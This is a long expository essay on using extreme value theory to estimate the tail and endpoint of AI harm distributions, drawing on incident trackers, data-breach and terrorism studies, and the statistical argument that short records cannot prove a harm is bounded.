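# Estimating the tail of AI harm distributions from short and shifting data

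## Harm distributions, tails and the basic tools for estimating them

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset, such as the worst flood in a century, the costliest insurance claim or the longest human life. Hydrologists, engineers and insurers use it to estimate how much worse an event could be than any that has happened so far. People who study the harms of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, since they need to work out what a few years of mostly small incidents can tell them about the largest one possible.

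Most AI incidents recorded so far have been minor. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates each incident on ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 are rated 1 ("negligible") and only 10 are rated 5 ("catastrophic"). The cases come largely from the press, which under-reports minor events according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so small incidents probably make up an even larger share of all incidents. The worst cases seem to be getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI systems that act on their own, describes a progression from a chatbot's invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025.

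A few very large events can outweigh all the others in a record combined. The textbook *Extreme Values*, by Smith and Weissman, describes fifteen years of insurance claims by a multinational oil company. Of 393 claims, the largest accounted for 26% of the total cost and the ten largest for 55%. An analyst who had every claim except the largest would have underestimated the company's average claim by about a quarter.

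### Severity, pathways and endpoints

Severity is the size of one incident's harm on a stated scale, such as deaths, dollars or records stolen. The scale needs units. MIT's ratings rank incidents, but as Giudici and colleagues stress, the labels do not justify treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A scale that stops at 5 also can't be used to extrapolate past the worst event.

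A harm pathway is one causal route from an AI system to harm, such as payment fraud or loss of control of an agent. It usually makes sense to study pathways separately, because there is no particular reason why a scam and a software fault should have the same worst case. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 involve malicious actors and 314 come from failures and limitations of the systems themselves.

The severities possible on one pathway, together with their probabilities, form a severity distribution. Its tail is the part that covers the rare, largest events. Its endpoint is the largest severity that the distribution allows. In symbols, let F(x) be the probability that an event's severity is at most x. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, give the standard definition:

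x_F = sup{x : F(x) < 1}

The endpoint of a harm distribution is the lowest level that no event can exceed. A harm is bounded if its endpoint is finite and unbounded otherwise.

The endpoint can be higher than the largest event so far. Trout and colleagues write that the upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising, but they can observe only a rise in the worst recorded case. The worst recorded case may be getting closer to an endpoint that has not changed.

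A harm is "effectively unbounded" if its endpoint is so remote that no realistic record comes near it. Statisticians often ignore such endpoints, and *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* notes that they can treat the endpoint as infinite in many practical applications.

Deaths show why the category is needed. World population caps any death toll at a little over 8 billion, so strictly speaking every AI harm that kills people is bounded. But that cap doesn't help a hospital, an insurer or a government decide whether to prepare for ten deaths or ten million. A cap is useful only if it is low enough to affect planning, for example because something about the pathway stops the harm at a thousand deaths or at the balance of one customer's account.

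### The largest event in each block

Most of the statistical work relies on two theorems. The older one concerns block maxima. An analyst divides the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest event in each. Smith and Weissman do this with temperatures in Kelowna, British Columbia, from 1984 to 2022. The highest value in their series, 44.6°C on 30 June 2021, is more than 5°C above the second-highest annual maximum, so anyone who in 2020 had taken the highest recorded temperature as the upper limit would have set it far too low.

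Write M for the largest of n independent events that share the distribution F. The chance that M stays at or below x is the chance that all n events do:

P(M ≤ x) = F(x)^n

As n grows, the right-hand side falls to zero for every x below the endpoint, so this shows only that the maximum approaches the endpoint. To learn more, we rescale the maximum. For each n, we subtract a suitable constant from M and divide by another, so that the result neither diverges nor collapses to a point, and look for a limiting distribution.

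Fisher and Tippett stated in 1928, and Gnedenko proved more rigorously in 1943, that if a limit of this kind exists it must belong to one of three types. The result resembles the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities tend to a bell curve whatever the quantities are, provided that their variance is finite. One formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, covers all three types:

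H(x) = exp{−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ)^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the location and ψ the scale. The shape parameter, ξ, fixes the type of tail:

- When ξ is positive (the Fréchet type), the tail is a power law. The chance of an event larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α), where α = 1/ξ is the tail index. The lower α is, the heavier the tail. There is no endpoint.
- When ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), the formula becomes exp{−exp(−(x − μ)/ψ)} and the tail falls off exponentially.
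- When ξ is negative (the Weibull type), the distribution has a finite endpoint.

This list simplifies the case of a zero shape parameter, which doesn't determine whether a distribution has a finite endpoint. A negative ξ implies a finite endpoint and a positive ξ rules one out, but Fraga Alves, de Haan and Neves (2011) point out in *Right Endpoint of a distribution in Gumbel Domain of Attraction* that the distributions whose maxima tend to the Gumbel type, where ξ is zero, include some with a finite endpoint and some without.

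### Events above a threshold

The block maxima method keeps only the largest event in each block. Five years of AI incidents yield five annual maxima, even if one of those years contained ten serious events. The alternative is to choose a severity threshold u and keep every event above it, called an exceedance.

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, explains the idea with a light bulb. Suppose that a bulb has already burned for t hours. How much longer will it last? For harms, the same question is how much further a loss will go once it has already passed $1 million. De Haan worked out the answer for unbounded distributions as t becomes large. Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, then established the general theory. For a high threshold u and any further amount y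 above zero, with the vertical bar standing for "given that":

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The right-hand side is the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for how far values exceed a threshold. Its scale σ depends on the threshold, while its ξ is the same as in the theorem on block maxima. At ξ = 0 the expression becomes exp(−y/σ). *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) gives the exact statement: as u rises towards the endpoint, the largest gap between the true distribution of the excess and the best-matched generalized Pareto shrinks to zero. This happens if and only if rescaled block maxima have a limit.

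For a negative ξ the bracket reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ. No exceedance can go further than that, which gives the endpoint directly:

endpoint = u − σ/ξ

*Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, applies this formula to human lifetimes. It also explains that if the model holds above u, it holds above any higher threshold u + v, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξv. If ξ drifts as the analyst raises the threshold, that suggests the original threshold was too low.

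### What has to be true first

The theorems need independent or nearly independent events. The oil company's file originally held 425 claims, but the analysts merged some that appeared to come from the same event. This problem is worse for AI incidents. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models, so one defect could produce losses at thousands of firms on the same day. Counting those losses as one event or as thousands gives very different severity distributions. Statisticians can adapt the theory to mild dependence, but they first have to decide what counts as an event.

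All the events must also come from one distribution. To use the fit for prediction, the analyst must assume stationarity, meaning that future events will come from that distribution too. This is a strong assumption for AI harms. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so an incident from two years ago involved a very different system.

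The tail must also be regular, which means roughly that the probability of an event falls smoothly as its size increases. Pickands notes that all common continuous distributions meet this condition, so it is seldom the main worry for losses in dollars. Counts, such as deaths, can be an exception because they move in whole steps. For some simple count distributions, these steps never become small relative to the remaining tail, so no exact limit exists.

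Finally, the threshold has to be high enough for the approximation to hold, and this condition can fail with no visible sign. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a stylised example. Most attackers in its model want profit, and none of their attacks causes a loss greater than some amount B. A small share want disruption and hit shared infrastructure, causing a much larger fixed loss M. If one attack in 1,000 is of this second kind, the worst 0.1% of losses comes entirely from infrastructure attacks, and the average loss within that 0.1% is M whatever the profit-seekers do. A threshold below B would capture mostly profit-seeking attacks, so the fit might look excellent but would not describe the infrastructure attacks that produce the largest losses. This result is a theorem about an assumed mix of attackers, not a finding about real ones,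 but the assumption is plausible.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst sets the threshold for a pathway at u = $1 million, and the scale is σ = $1 million. An incident has just passed the threshold, and the analyst wants to estimate the chance that it goes on to pass $100 million. The further amount is y = $99 million, so y/σ = 99.

With ξ = 0.7, the formula gives (1 + 0.7 × 99)^(−1/0.7) = 70.3^(−1.43), or about 0.2%. With ξ = 0, it gives exp(−99), which is about 10^−43. With ξ = −0.2, the endpoint is 1 + 1/0.2 = $6 million, so the chance is zero.

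| | ξ = 0.7 | ξ = 0 | ξ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median exceedance | $1.89 million | $1.69 million | $1.65 million |
| Loss that 1 exceedance in 100 passes | $35.5 million | $5.6 million | $4.0 million |
| Loss that 1 exceedance in 10,000 passes | about $900 million | $10.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Chance that an exceedance passes $100 million | about 0.2% | about 10^−43 | zero |
| Endpoint | none | none | $6 million |

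In the top row, a typical exceedance is nearly the same size in all three cases, so someone who looked only at ordinary incidents would have trouble telling the cases apart. Almost all of the difference is in events that a short record may not contain.

A probability of 0.2% is large enough to matter in practice. If the pathway produced 50 exceedances a year, a loss above $100 million would occur about once every nine years. The figure is also sensitive to ξ. It drops to 0.04% at ξ = 0.5 and rises to 1% at ξ = 1, a 25-fold difference, and estimates of ξ from small samples can easily span that range. The value of 10^−43 effectively means "never", but it holds only if the exponential model is exactly right about losses a hundred times the threshold, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence.

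De Haan's light bulb example illustrates the effect of ξ. If a loss has already reached $5 million, the rule for a raised threshold gives the expected further loss. At ξ = 0.7 it is $12.7 million, because the expected further loss grows with the loss already reached. At ξ = 0 it is $1 million, the same as at the start, because an exponential tail is memoryless. At ξ = −0.2 it is about $170,000, because the loss is already close to the endpoint.

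The example also shows what "effectively unbounded" means. At ξ = −0.001 the harm is bounded, with an endpoint of about $1 billion, while at ξ = 0 it has no endpoint. Yet in both cases one exceedance in 10,000 is larger than $10.2 million, to the nearest $100,000. Ten thousand exceedances would not be enough to tell the two models apart, and no AI pathway has close to that many well-measured exceedances above $1 million.

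### When the average never settles

Heavy tails also make the average of a record less reliable. For a power law, de Haan shows that the average of severity raised to a power is finite only if that power is below α. The variance involves the second power, so it is infinite when α is 2 or less (ξ of 1/2 or more), and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less (ξ of 1 or more).

When a distribution has an infinite mean, each event is still finite, and so is the average of any sample. But the sample average keeps climbing as data accumulate, because sooner or later an event arrives that is about as large as all the earlier ones combined. At α = 0.8, the typical sample average grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of events, so a record ten thousand times as long has an average about ten times as large. If an insurer charges each customer the average loss plus a margin, no premium is enough,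 and taking on more customers with the same risk raises the average loss per customer.

When ξ = 0.7, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the sample average still converges, but slowly. Halving its typical error takes about ten times as many events, compared with four times as many for a distribution with finite variance.

A mean number of deaths cannot be infinite, because population caps every death toll. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, accordingly has a chapter on "apparently infinite-mean phenomena", and another, with Pasquale Cirillo, on violent conflict. But the mean can still depend largely on the cap. Suppose that incidents which kill at least ten people follow a power law with α = 0.8, and count any toll above the world's population as 8 billion. Half of these incidents kill fewer than 24 people, but the mean is about 3,000. Lowering the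 cap to 8 million reduces the mean to about 700. Yet only one such incident in 10,000 would kill more than a million people, so a record of a few hundred incidents would probably contain none of that size.

### Four views on whether a harm has a limit

Some analysts think the methods above can already be used to estimate the shape of the tail from incident records, though with wide margins of error. Sceptics answer that records can never prove a harm is bounded, because some unbounded distribution will always fit a finite record about as well as a bounded one. Others look for limits in the mechanism of the harm, such as a cap on what an agent can spend, and treat past incidents as secondary evidence. Still others would replace the long record with tests of AI models. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory to forecast the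 worst response risk among queries that nobody has yet sent.

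## The view that incident records can reveal the tail

Insurers rarely understand every mechanism that could produce their worst loss, so they look for a pattern in the sizes of past losses and extend it to larger ones. The case for doing the same with AI harms is that in many fields the sizes of harmful events form a smooth curve, even though each event has its own causes. If the curve is smooth, the common, moderate events carry information about the rare, enormous ones.

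Didier Sornette, a risk researcher at ETH Zurich, and Aaron Clauset, of the University of Colorado, did much of the empirical work behind this view. They studied data breaches and terrorist attacks, which are man-made and involve adversaries who adapt. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in their *Rejoinder* to critics of a study of terrorism, find it puzzling that the worldwide distribution of death tolls is smooth even though any one attack depends on chance details of planning and place. They infer that the frequency of much smaller attacks may be enough to estimate the chance of a very large one.

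### The Hill estimator

The usual starting point is the Hill estimator, which turns a list of large losses into an estimate of the tail index α. It relies on a simple property of power laws. If losses above a threshold u follow a power law, the logarithm of x/u (the ratio of a loss to the threshold) averages 1/α. So the analyst takes the k exceedances, averages those logarithms and inverts the result:

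α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 5.66, so the estimate is 5/5.66, or 0.88, and the fitted tail has an infinite mean. Without the $20 million loss, the estimate is 1.5 and the mean is finite. Five losses are too few to fit a tail, but the example shows how much one event can matter, even though the logarithm reduces its influence.

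The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A common method is to compute the estimate for many values of k, each time using the k-th largest loss as the threshold, and plot the results. If the estimates level off, the plateau gives α. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) suggest using the largest 1% to 5% of the record as a rough guide. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, the estimates level off at about 0.85. For AT&T's share price they never level off, so the method gives no clear answer.

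The Hill estimator can't detect an endpoint. Every exceedance is larger than the threshold, so every logarithm is positive, which makes the estimate positive too. An analyst who wants to leave open whether a harm is bounded has to fit the generalized Pareto distribution instead. The usual method is maximum likelihood, choosing the ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable.

### Testing whether the tail is a power law

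An analyst can fit a power law to any set of losses, so an estimate of α means little until they have checked that a power law is a reasonable description. Researchers used to judge this by eye, drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and measuring the slope.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They generated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. The slopes of the histograms implied tail indices between about 0.2 and 0.5, so an analyst who trusted them would have declared the mean infinite when it was finite. Maximum likelihood, which for a power law is equivalent to the Hill estimator, recovered the right answer. (Their α is the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index. The figures here are all tail indices.)

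The procedure they recommend has four steps:

1. **Choose the threshold.** Try each plausible threshold in turn. Fit a power law to the losses above it and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted model. Keep the threshold with the smallest distance. A threshold that is too low lets in losses that don't follow the power law and biases the fit, while one that is too high throws away good data.
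2. **Fit the tail.** Estimate α from the exceedances and work out its standard error.
3. **Test the fit by simulation.** Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, put each through the same fitting process and measure its distance from its own best fit. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger distance than the real one. If it is above 0.1, the power law is plausible. Otherwise, reject it.
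4. **Compare it with rivals.** Compute how probable the data are under the power law and under an alternative, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The sign shows which model fits better, but if the value is not significantly different from zero, the data don't favour either.

The third step needs a simulation because the standard table for this test, Kolmogorov's, doesn't apply. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* explains that the table assumes the analyst chose the curve without looking at the data. A curve fitted to the data will lie closer to them, so the table makes bad fits look acceptable.

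The procedure can reject a power law. Clauset and colleagues applied it to 24 datasets that others had described as power laws, and several failed. But they caution that passing does not prove that data follow a power law. They drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve), and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They advise caution with fewer than about 50 exceedances, mainly because alternatives are hard to rule out. Estimating the threshold well can take far more data, and took about 1,000 exceedances in a test they designed to be difficult.

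### Data breaches

Data breaches are probably the closest precedent for AI harms, because the technology was changing quickly, reporting was patchy and the record was short. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. They measured severity by the number of personal records exposed, such as credit card or social security numbers. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 over more than three orders of magnitude.

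Because the tail index is below 1, the total number of stolen records grows faster than the number of breaches. Even if breaches happen at a constant rate, doubling the observation period multiplies the typical total by about 2.7. Maillart and Sornette point out that the internet could therefore seem to be getting more dangerous even if the risk has not changed.

The most encouraging result for people who want to extrapolate is that the tail was stable. The number of breaches per month grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the sizes followed the same curve before and after. Businesses, educational institutions, government agencies and medical organisations also had statistically similar distributions. So a hazard can become much more frequent while the ratio of large events to small ones stays about the same, at least for a few years.

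Maillart and Sornette also compared the power law with the stretched exponential, a more flexible family that includes the power law as a limiting case. For events involving more than 70,000 records, the extra flexibility didn't improve the fit significantly, but below that level it did. They attribute the difference to missing data, because thefts from home computers must be very common but hardly appear in the database. Small AI incidents are also under-reported, but missing small events have little effect on a tail estimate as long as the threshold is above the level at which reporting becomes patchy.

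A decade later, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) analysed 1,713 breaches in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, each of more than 10,000 records, from January 2005 to September 2017. By then, hacks by outsiders had a heavier tail than before, with an index of about 0.35. In the second quarter of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many records hackers would steal from US organisations in the second half of that year.

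The model had separate parts for the number of hacks and the size of each. The number of hacks followed a rising trend that had reached 35 to 38 per half-year by late 2017. The sizes followed a power law with α = 0.35, a minimum of 10,000 records and an assumed maximum of 10 billion. The median forecast was a total of 0.5 billion records lost. The model put the chance of losing more than 7 billion at about 5%, and a loss that large would have roughly doubled the number of records ever lost to hacking.

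Those figures depend mostly on the size of the single largest breach. With 40 hacks in the half-year, the model implies that the largest would typically expose roughly 400 million records, which is most of the median total. The 5% chance that the total exceeds 7 billion records comes almost entirely from the chance of one very large breach.

Wheatley and colleagues' own figures show that the outcome was towards the top of the forecast range, not near the median as they write in their abstract. By May 2019 they had counted about 4.5 billion stolen records for the period, which is nine times the median and not far below 5.4 billion, the level that the model gave a 10% chance of exceeding. They also expected late reports to add about 20% more events.

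This is only modest evidence for the method. One half-year is a single trial, and almost any total below 7 billion would have looked compatible with the model. The forecast was still useful because it gave a realistic probability to a total many times larger than the median. An organisation that planned only for the median would have been badly unprepared.

### Terrorist attacks on the scale of 9/11

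Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They counted 2,749 deaths in the New York attacks. The next-largest event, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

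They first removed 9/11 from the data. Then they drew a new dataset of the same size at random from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed, and fitted a tail to it. From the fit they calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more:

1 − F(2,749)^n

Here F is the fitted distribution and n is the number of attacks in the tail, including one for the attack they removed. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the answers. The resampling shows how much the result depends on which large attacks happened to be in the record.

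| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 29.9% | 20.3% to 40.5% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 34.7% | 18.2% to 66.9% |
| Stretched exponential | 18.7% | 11.5% to 27.2% |
| Lognormal | 11.2% | 6.3% to 17.2% |

The figure in the top row can be checked against the fitted power law, which has a tail index of 1.4 and gives each deadly attack a chance of about 0.000027 of being this large. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected events, and so about a 30% chance of at least one.

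All four estimates are well above 1%, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would have called the event statistically unlikely. They got similar results when they cut the record off in 1998. This is probably the best evidence for extrapolation, because an analyst in 1998 had never seen an attack close to this scale but could have calculated that one was a realistic possibility. But Clauset and Woodard did the calculation after 9/11, and chose to study terrorism partly because of it.

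Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 are much less precise. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the three tail models gave a 4% to 12% chance of another attack of that size. With 2,000 a year the range was 19% to 46%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about the number of attacks, which perfect knowledge of the tail would not have removed.

The estimates also depend on how the analyst groups attacks. International attacks, where the attacker and the target come from different countries, made up only 12% of the database but had a heavier tail, with an index of 0.93. When Clauset and Woodard fitted them separately, the estimated chance of at least one on the scale of 9/11 was 47.5%. The main estimate for attacks of any kind was about 30%, even though the true chance for all attacks can't be lower than the chance for international attacks alone. The intervals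 overlap, so the discrepancy may be sampling error. Fitting each type of weapon separately and combining the results raised the overall estimate to 56.4%. The choice of grouping therefore affected the estimate about as much as the choice of tail model did.

Critics questioned how best to model rare events, and whether attacks are independent and come from one distribution, according to Paddock (2013) in an *Editorial* on the debate. White (2013), in a *Discussion* of the study, objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that it would be foolish to believe strictly that attacks are independent and come from one distribution, for example over very long periods. They defend the assumption as a reasonable approximation for the whole world over a few decades, and suggest that many roughly independent local conflicts average out, much as birth rates are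 regular although nobody can predict a particular conception.

### How many events it takes

Breaches and terrorism both have longer records than most AI harms. A shorter record generally means a larger standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. With k exceedances, the standard error is about α/√k for the Hill estimator and about (1 + ξ)/√k for the shape parameter ξ in a generalized Pareto fit. Both formulas are large-sample approximations that assume the model is correct above the threshold.

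Fairly little data is enough to detect a heavy tail. If the estimated tail index α̂ is 0.7 and the number of exceedances k is 50, the standard error is about 0.1, and the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.89. The whole interval is below 1, so 50 exceedances are enough to conclude that the mean is infinite.

That conclusion depends on assuming a power law, however. With the same 50 exceedances, a generalized Pareto fit would estimate ξ at 1.43, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.10. The interval lies entirely above zero, which is evidence against a nearby endpoint, but it includes values below 1, for which the mean is finite. Excluding those values would take about 124 exceedances. The Hill estimator appears more precise partly because it rules out other kinds of tail in advance.

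Showing that a harm is bounded usually takes much more data. Suppose the estimate is ξ = −0.1. To distinguish this from zero at the usual 95% level, 1.96 × 0.9/√k must be smaller than 0.1, which takes about 311 exceedances. If these are the top 5% of the record, the record must contain about 6,200 events.

| Shape parameter ξ | Distance from threshold to endpoint | Exceedances needed | Total events, if the top 5% are used |
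|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 20σ | about 1,390 | about 27,700 |
| −0.1 | 10σ | about 311 | about 6,200 |
| −0.2 | 5σ | about 62 | about 1,200 |
| −0.3 | 3.3σ | about 21 | about 420 |

A strongly negative ξ is much easier to detect, as the bottom row shows. The formula is only a rough guide with so few exceedances, and it doesn't hold when ξ is −0.5 or below.

These numbers are also optimistic because, if the true value is −0.1, the estimate will be closer to zero than that about half the time, and the analyst will then fail to detect the endpoint. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 640 exceedances instead of 311.

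The table follows a simple rule. Let d be the distance from the threshold to the endpoint, measured in units of σ, so that d = −1/ξ. The number of exceedances needed is then:

k ≈ 3.84 × (d − 1)²

The number of exceedances needed to detect an endpoint grows roughly with the square of its distance from the threshold. With a threshold and a scale of $1 million each, an analyst needs about 62 exceedances to detect an endpoint at $6 million, but about 38,000 for one at $101 million. In practice, this method can only find a limit that lies just beyond the largest events on record.

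Current AI records fall well short of this. The top 5% of the 1,498 incidents in MIT's tracker would be 75 exceedances. Even if they all belonged to one pathway and had exact losses attached, an analyst could distinguish ξ from zero only if ξ were about −0.19 or lower. Actuaries can reply that they often don't need to find an endpoint. Knowing that a tail is heavy may be enough to set a price or decide how much capital to hold, and a short record can show that.

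### Two fits to the same breaches

An endpoint is hard to find even when the data include many large events, as the hacking data do. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a power law, a "truncated" power law (one with an upper limit) and a lognormal to hacks since 2014. They compared the models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable each model makes the data, where a number closer to zero is better.

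| Threshold (records) | Exceedances | Power law | Truncated power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 167 | −341 | −338 | −340 |
| 100,000 | 101 | −208 | −204 | −205 |
| 1 million | 47 | −90 | −87 | −89 |

The plain power law fits significantly worse than the others. The largest breaches are smaller than it predicts, so the tail bends downwards. The truncated power law and the lognormal both reproduce this bend and are statistically indistinguishable. But the truncated power law bends because breaches are approaching a maximum size, whereas the lognormal's tail gets gradually thinner without ever ending.

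The slight lead of the truncated power law is not strong evidence for a limit either. Wheatley and colleagues set the limit at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack in their data. This is the lowest limit the data allow and, for this kind of model, the one that fits best. But they put the largest possible breach in the tens of billions of records, expected that maximum to grow, and used a limit of 10 billion in their forecast.

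This result is consistent with the claim that a strongly negative ξ is easy to detect, because the truncated power law shows its limiting shape only very close to its endpoint. In the limit, it has ξ = −1, while the lognormal has ξ = 0. With α = 0.35, the cut-off reduces the chance of exceeding a given size by less than a tenth at one-thousandth of the limit, and by nearly half at one-tenth of it. From a threshold of 25,000 records, the tail looks almost like an ordinary power law. The sample-size table applies only once the threshold is high enough for the generalized Pareto approximation to hold, and there may be hardly any breaches above that threshold.

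More data would help, but perhaps not enough. Clauset and Woodard had roughly a thousand attacks with ten or more deaths, and still couldn't distinguish the power law from the lognormal or the stretched exponential. They reported the results of all three models instead of averaging them, because an average can hide uncertainty about the tail's shape. The uncertainty was tolerable for their question, since the answers ranged only from 11% to 35%. Models that fit equally well tend to agree about events a few times larger than those on record, but to disagree more about even larger ones.

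### Borrowing a tail from another hazard

If AI records are too short, analysts can try to borrow a tail from a hazard with a better record. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these borrowed models "lookalike distributions". In one version, the analyst starts with the distribution of outcomes for a comparable system without AI, such as the time that an automated warehouse takes to pick an order. The AI system then behaves like the old one most of the time, but with a small probability ε it fails in a much more extreme way:

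F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_old(t) + ε F_extreme(t)

The extreme part might be a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ by judging how prone the AI system is to rare failures, and revise them as real data arrive. In a simpler version, the analyst first assumes that the AI system has the same distribution as the old one, then re-estimates the parameters and tests the fit as incidents accumulate.

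Borrowing of this kind has precedents in insurance. Chen and Wang note that a standard document for Switzerland's insurance solvency test gives default tail indices for major types of damage, mostly between 1 and 2. They also collect estimates for many other hazards, including 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight banking business lines, and about 0.65 for detected corporate fraud.

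Given these figures, an actuary with no useful data on AI-enabled fraud might reasonably be cautious and assume a tail index of around 0.7 to 1 until there is evidence of a lighter tail.

But there is no one agreed tail index, even within a single category of hazard. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, used a leading commercial database of 132,126 cyber events. Only 3,792 of them, less than 3%, had both a known financial loss and the company details needed for the analysis. The estimated tail index varied widely with the choice of estimator and with whether the analyst discarded some of the largest reported losses as unreliable. Depending on these choices, insurance against the same risk could look affordable or prohibitively expensive.

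In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed more than 200,000 cyber complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a finite mean, which would make the risk insurable in principle. The complaints came from people and companies in rural areas and the outskirts of towns. The conflicting index of 0.6 to 0.7 comes partly from a database of operational losses above $100,000. Both databases record cyber losses, but they cover different victims. To choose a comparable dataset for an AI harm, an analyst has to know whom the harm will affect and how, which is often still unknown.

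The unit of severity can change the answer as well, so an analyst can't simply carry a tail index from one scale to another. Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7 is for the number of records stolen, while an insurer pays in dollars. Wheatley and colleagues cite one study in which the cost of a breach rises with its size to the power 0.76, and another, covering larger breaches, in which the power is 0.3. If size determined cost exactly, the tail index for cost would be 0.7 divided by that power. That would be 0.92 for the first study, which implies an infinite mean cost, and 2.3 for the second, which implies a finite mean and variance. Neither figure is reliable, because real costs vary a lot for breaches of the same size.

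Perrier's own demonstration simulates an invented three-stage logistics chain and uses no real incidents. In one simulation, replacing all three stages with AI cut the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Perrier built the rare, severe failures into the simulation, for example by giving the AI forecasting stage about a 2% chance of drawing from a separate distribution of extreme errors. An analyst who adds a generalized Pareto tail with a positive ξ assumes that the distribution has no upper endpoint, and only data from the AI system itself could show whether that assumption is right.

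## The view that records can never show a harm to be bounded

Sceptics argue that every conclusion about an endpoint rests on an assumption like the positive ξ in Perrier's model. They infer that any finite endpoint an analysis produces must come from the analyst's choice of model.

Statisticians have proved versions of this claim since the 1950s. The proofs are short and cover every possible method of analysis, but they assume the unknown distribution could take almost any form. Most of the dispute is about whether someone who studies AI harms can justifiably rule out the forms that the proofs rely on.

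### Conclusions that work in one direction

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, asked what data can establish about a distribution when the analyst assumes almost nothing about it. For some features, only one-sided statements are possible. One of his examples is the number of modes, or peaks. Data may support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a distribution has at least three peaks, but no amount of data can support the claim that it has at most three, because a fourth could be too small to show up.

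Donoho's method considers all the distributions close enough to the data to be plausible and finds the smallest value of the feature among them. If this set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the true value is at least that large with the same confidence. There is no matching upper limit, because the set also contains distributions with any number of tiny extra peaks.

The same reasoning applies to the endpoint. With 1,500 incidents, the standard 95% band extends about 3.5 percentage points on either side of the observed cumulative distribution. Some distributions inside that band put 3% of events at a billion dollars, and others put that 3% at a trillion. The analyst can say that the endpoint is at least as large as the largest event so far, but has no basis for setting an upper limit on it.

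### A proof by contamination

Suppose that a harm really is bounded, with a distribution F and an endpoint of $10 million. Now imagine another harm that behaves in the same way, except that one event in 30,000 comes from a power law H that starts at $1 billion:

G = (1 − ε)F + εH, with ε = 1/30,000

This contaminated distribution, G, is unbounded. But a record of 1,500 incidents, about the size of MIT's tracker, has a 95% chance of containing no event from H:

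(1 − 1/30,000)^1,500 ≈ 0.951

When that happens, the record is exactly what F could have produced, and nothing in it hints at the contamination.

Suppose an analyst has a procedure that correctly declares F bounded 95% of the time. Applied to incidents from G, which is unbounded, the same procedure must wrongly declare the harm bounded at least 0.951 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time.

The argument applies to any procedure that uses only the record, whether it is a generalized Pareto fit, a neural network or a panel of experts. A longer record doesn't help, because a smaller contamination rate ε has the same effect. With 1.5 million incidents, a rate of one contaminating event in 30 million is enough.

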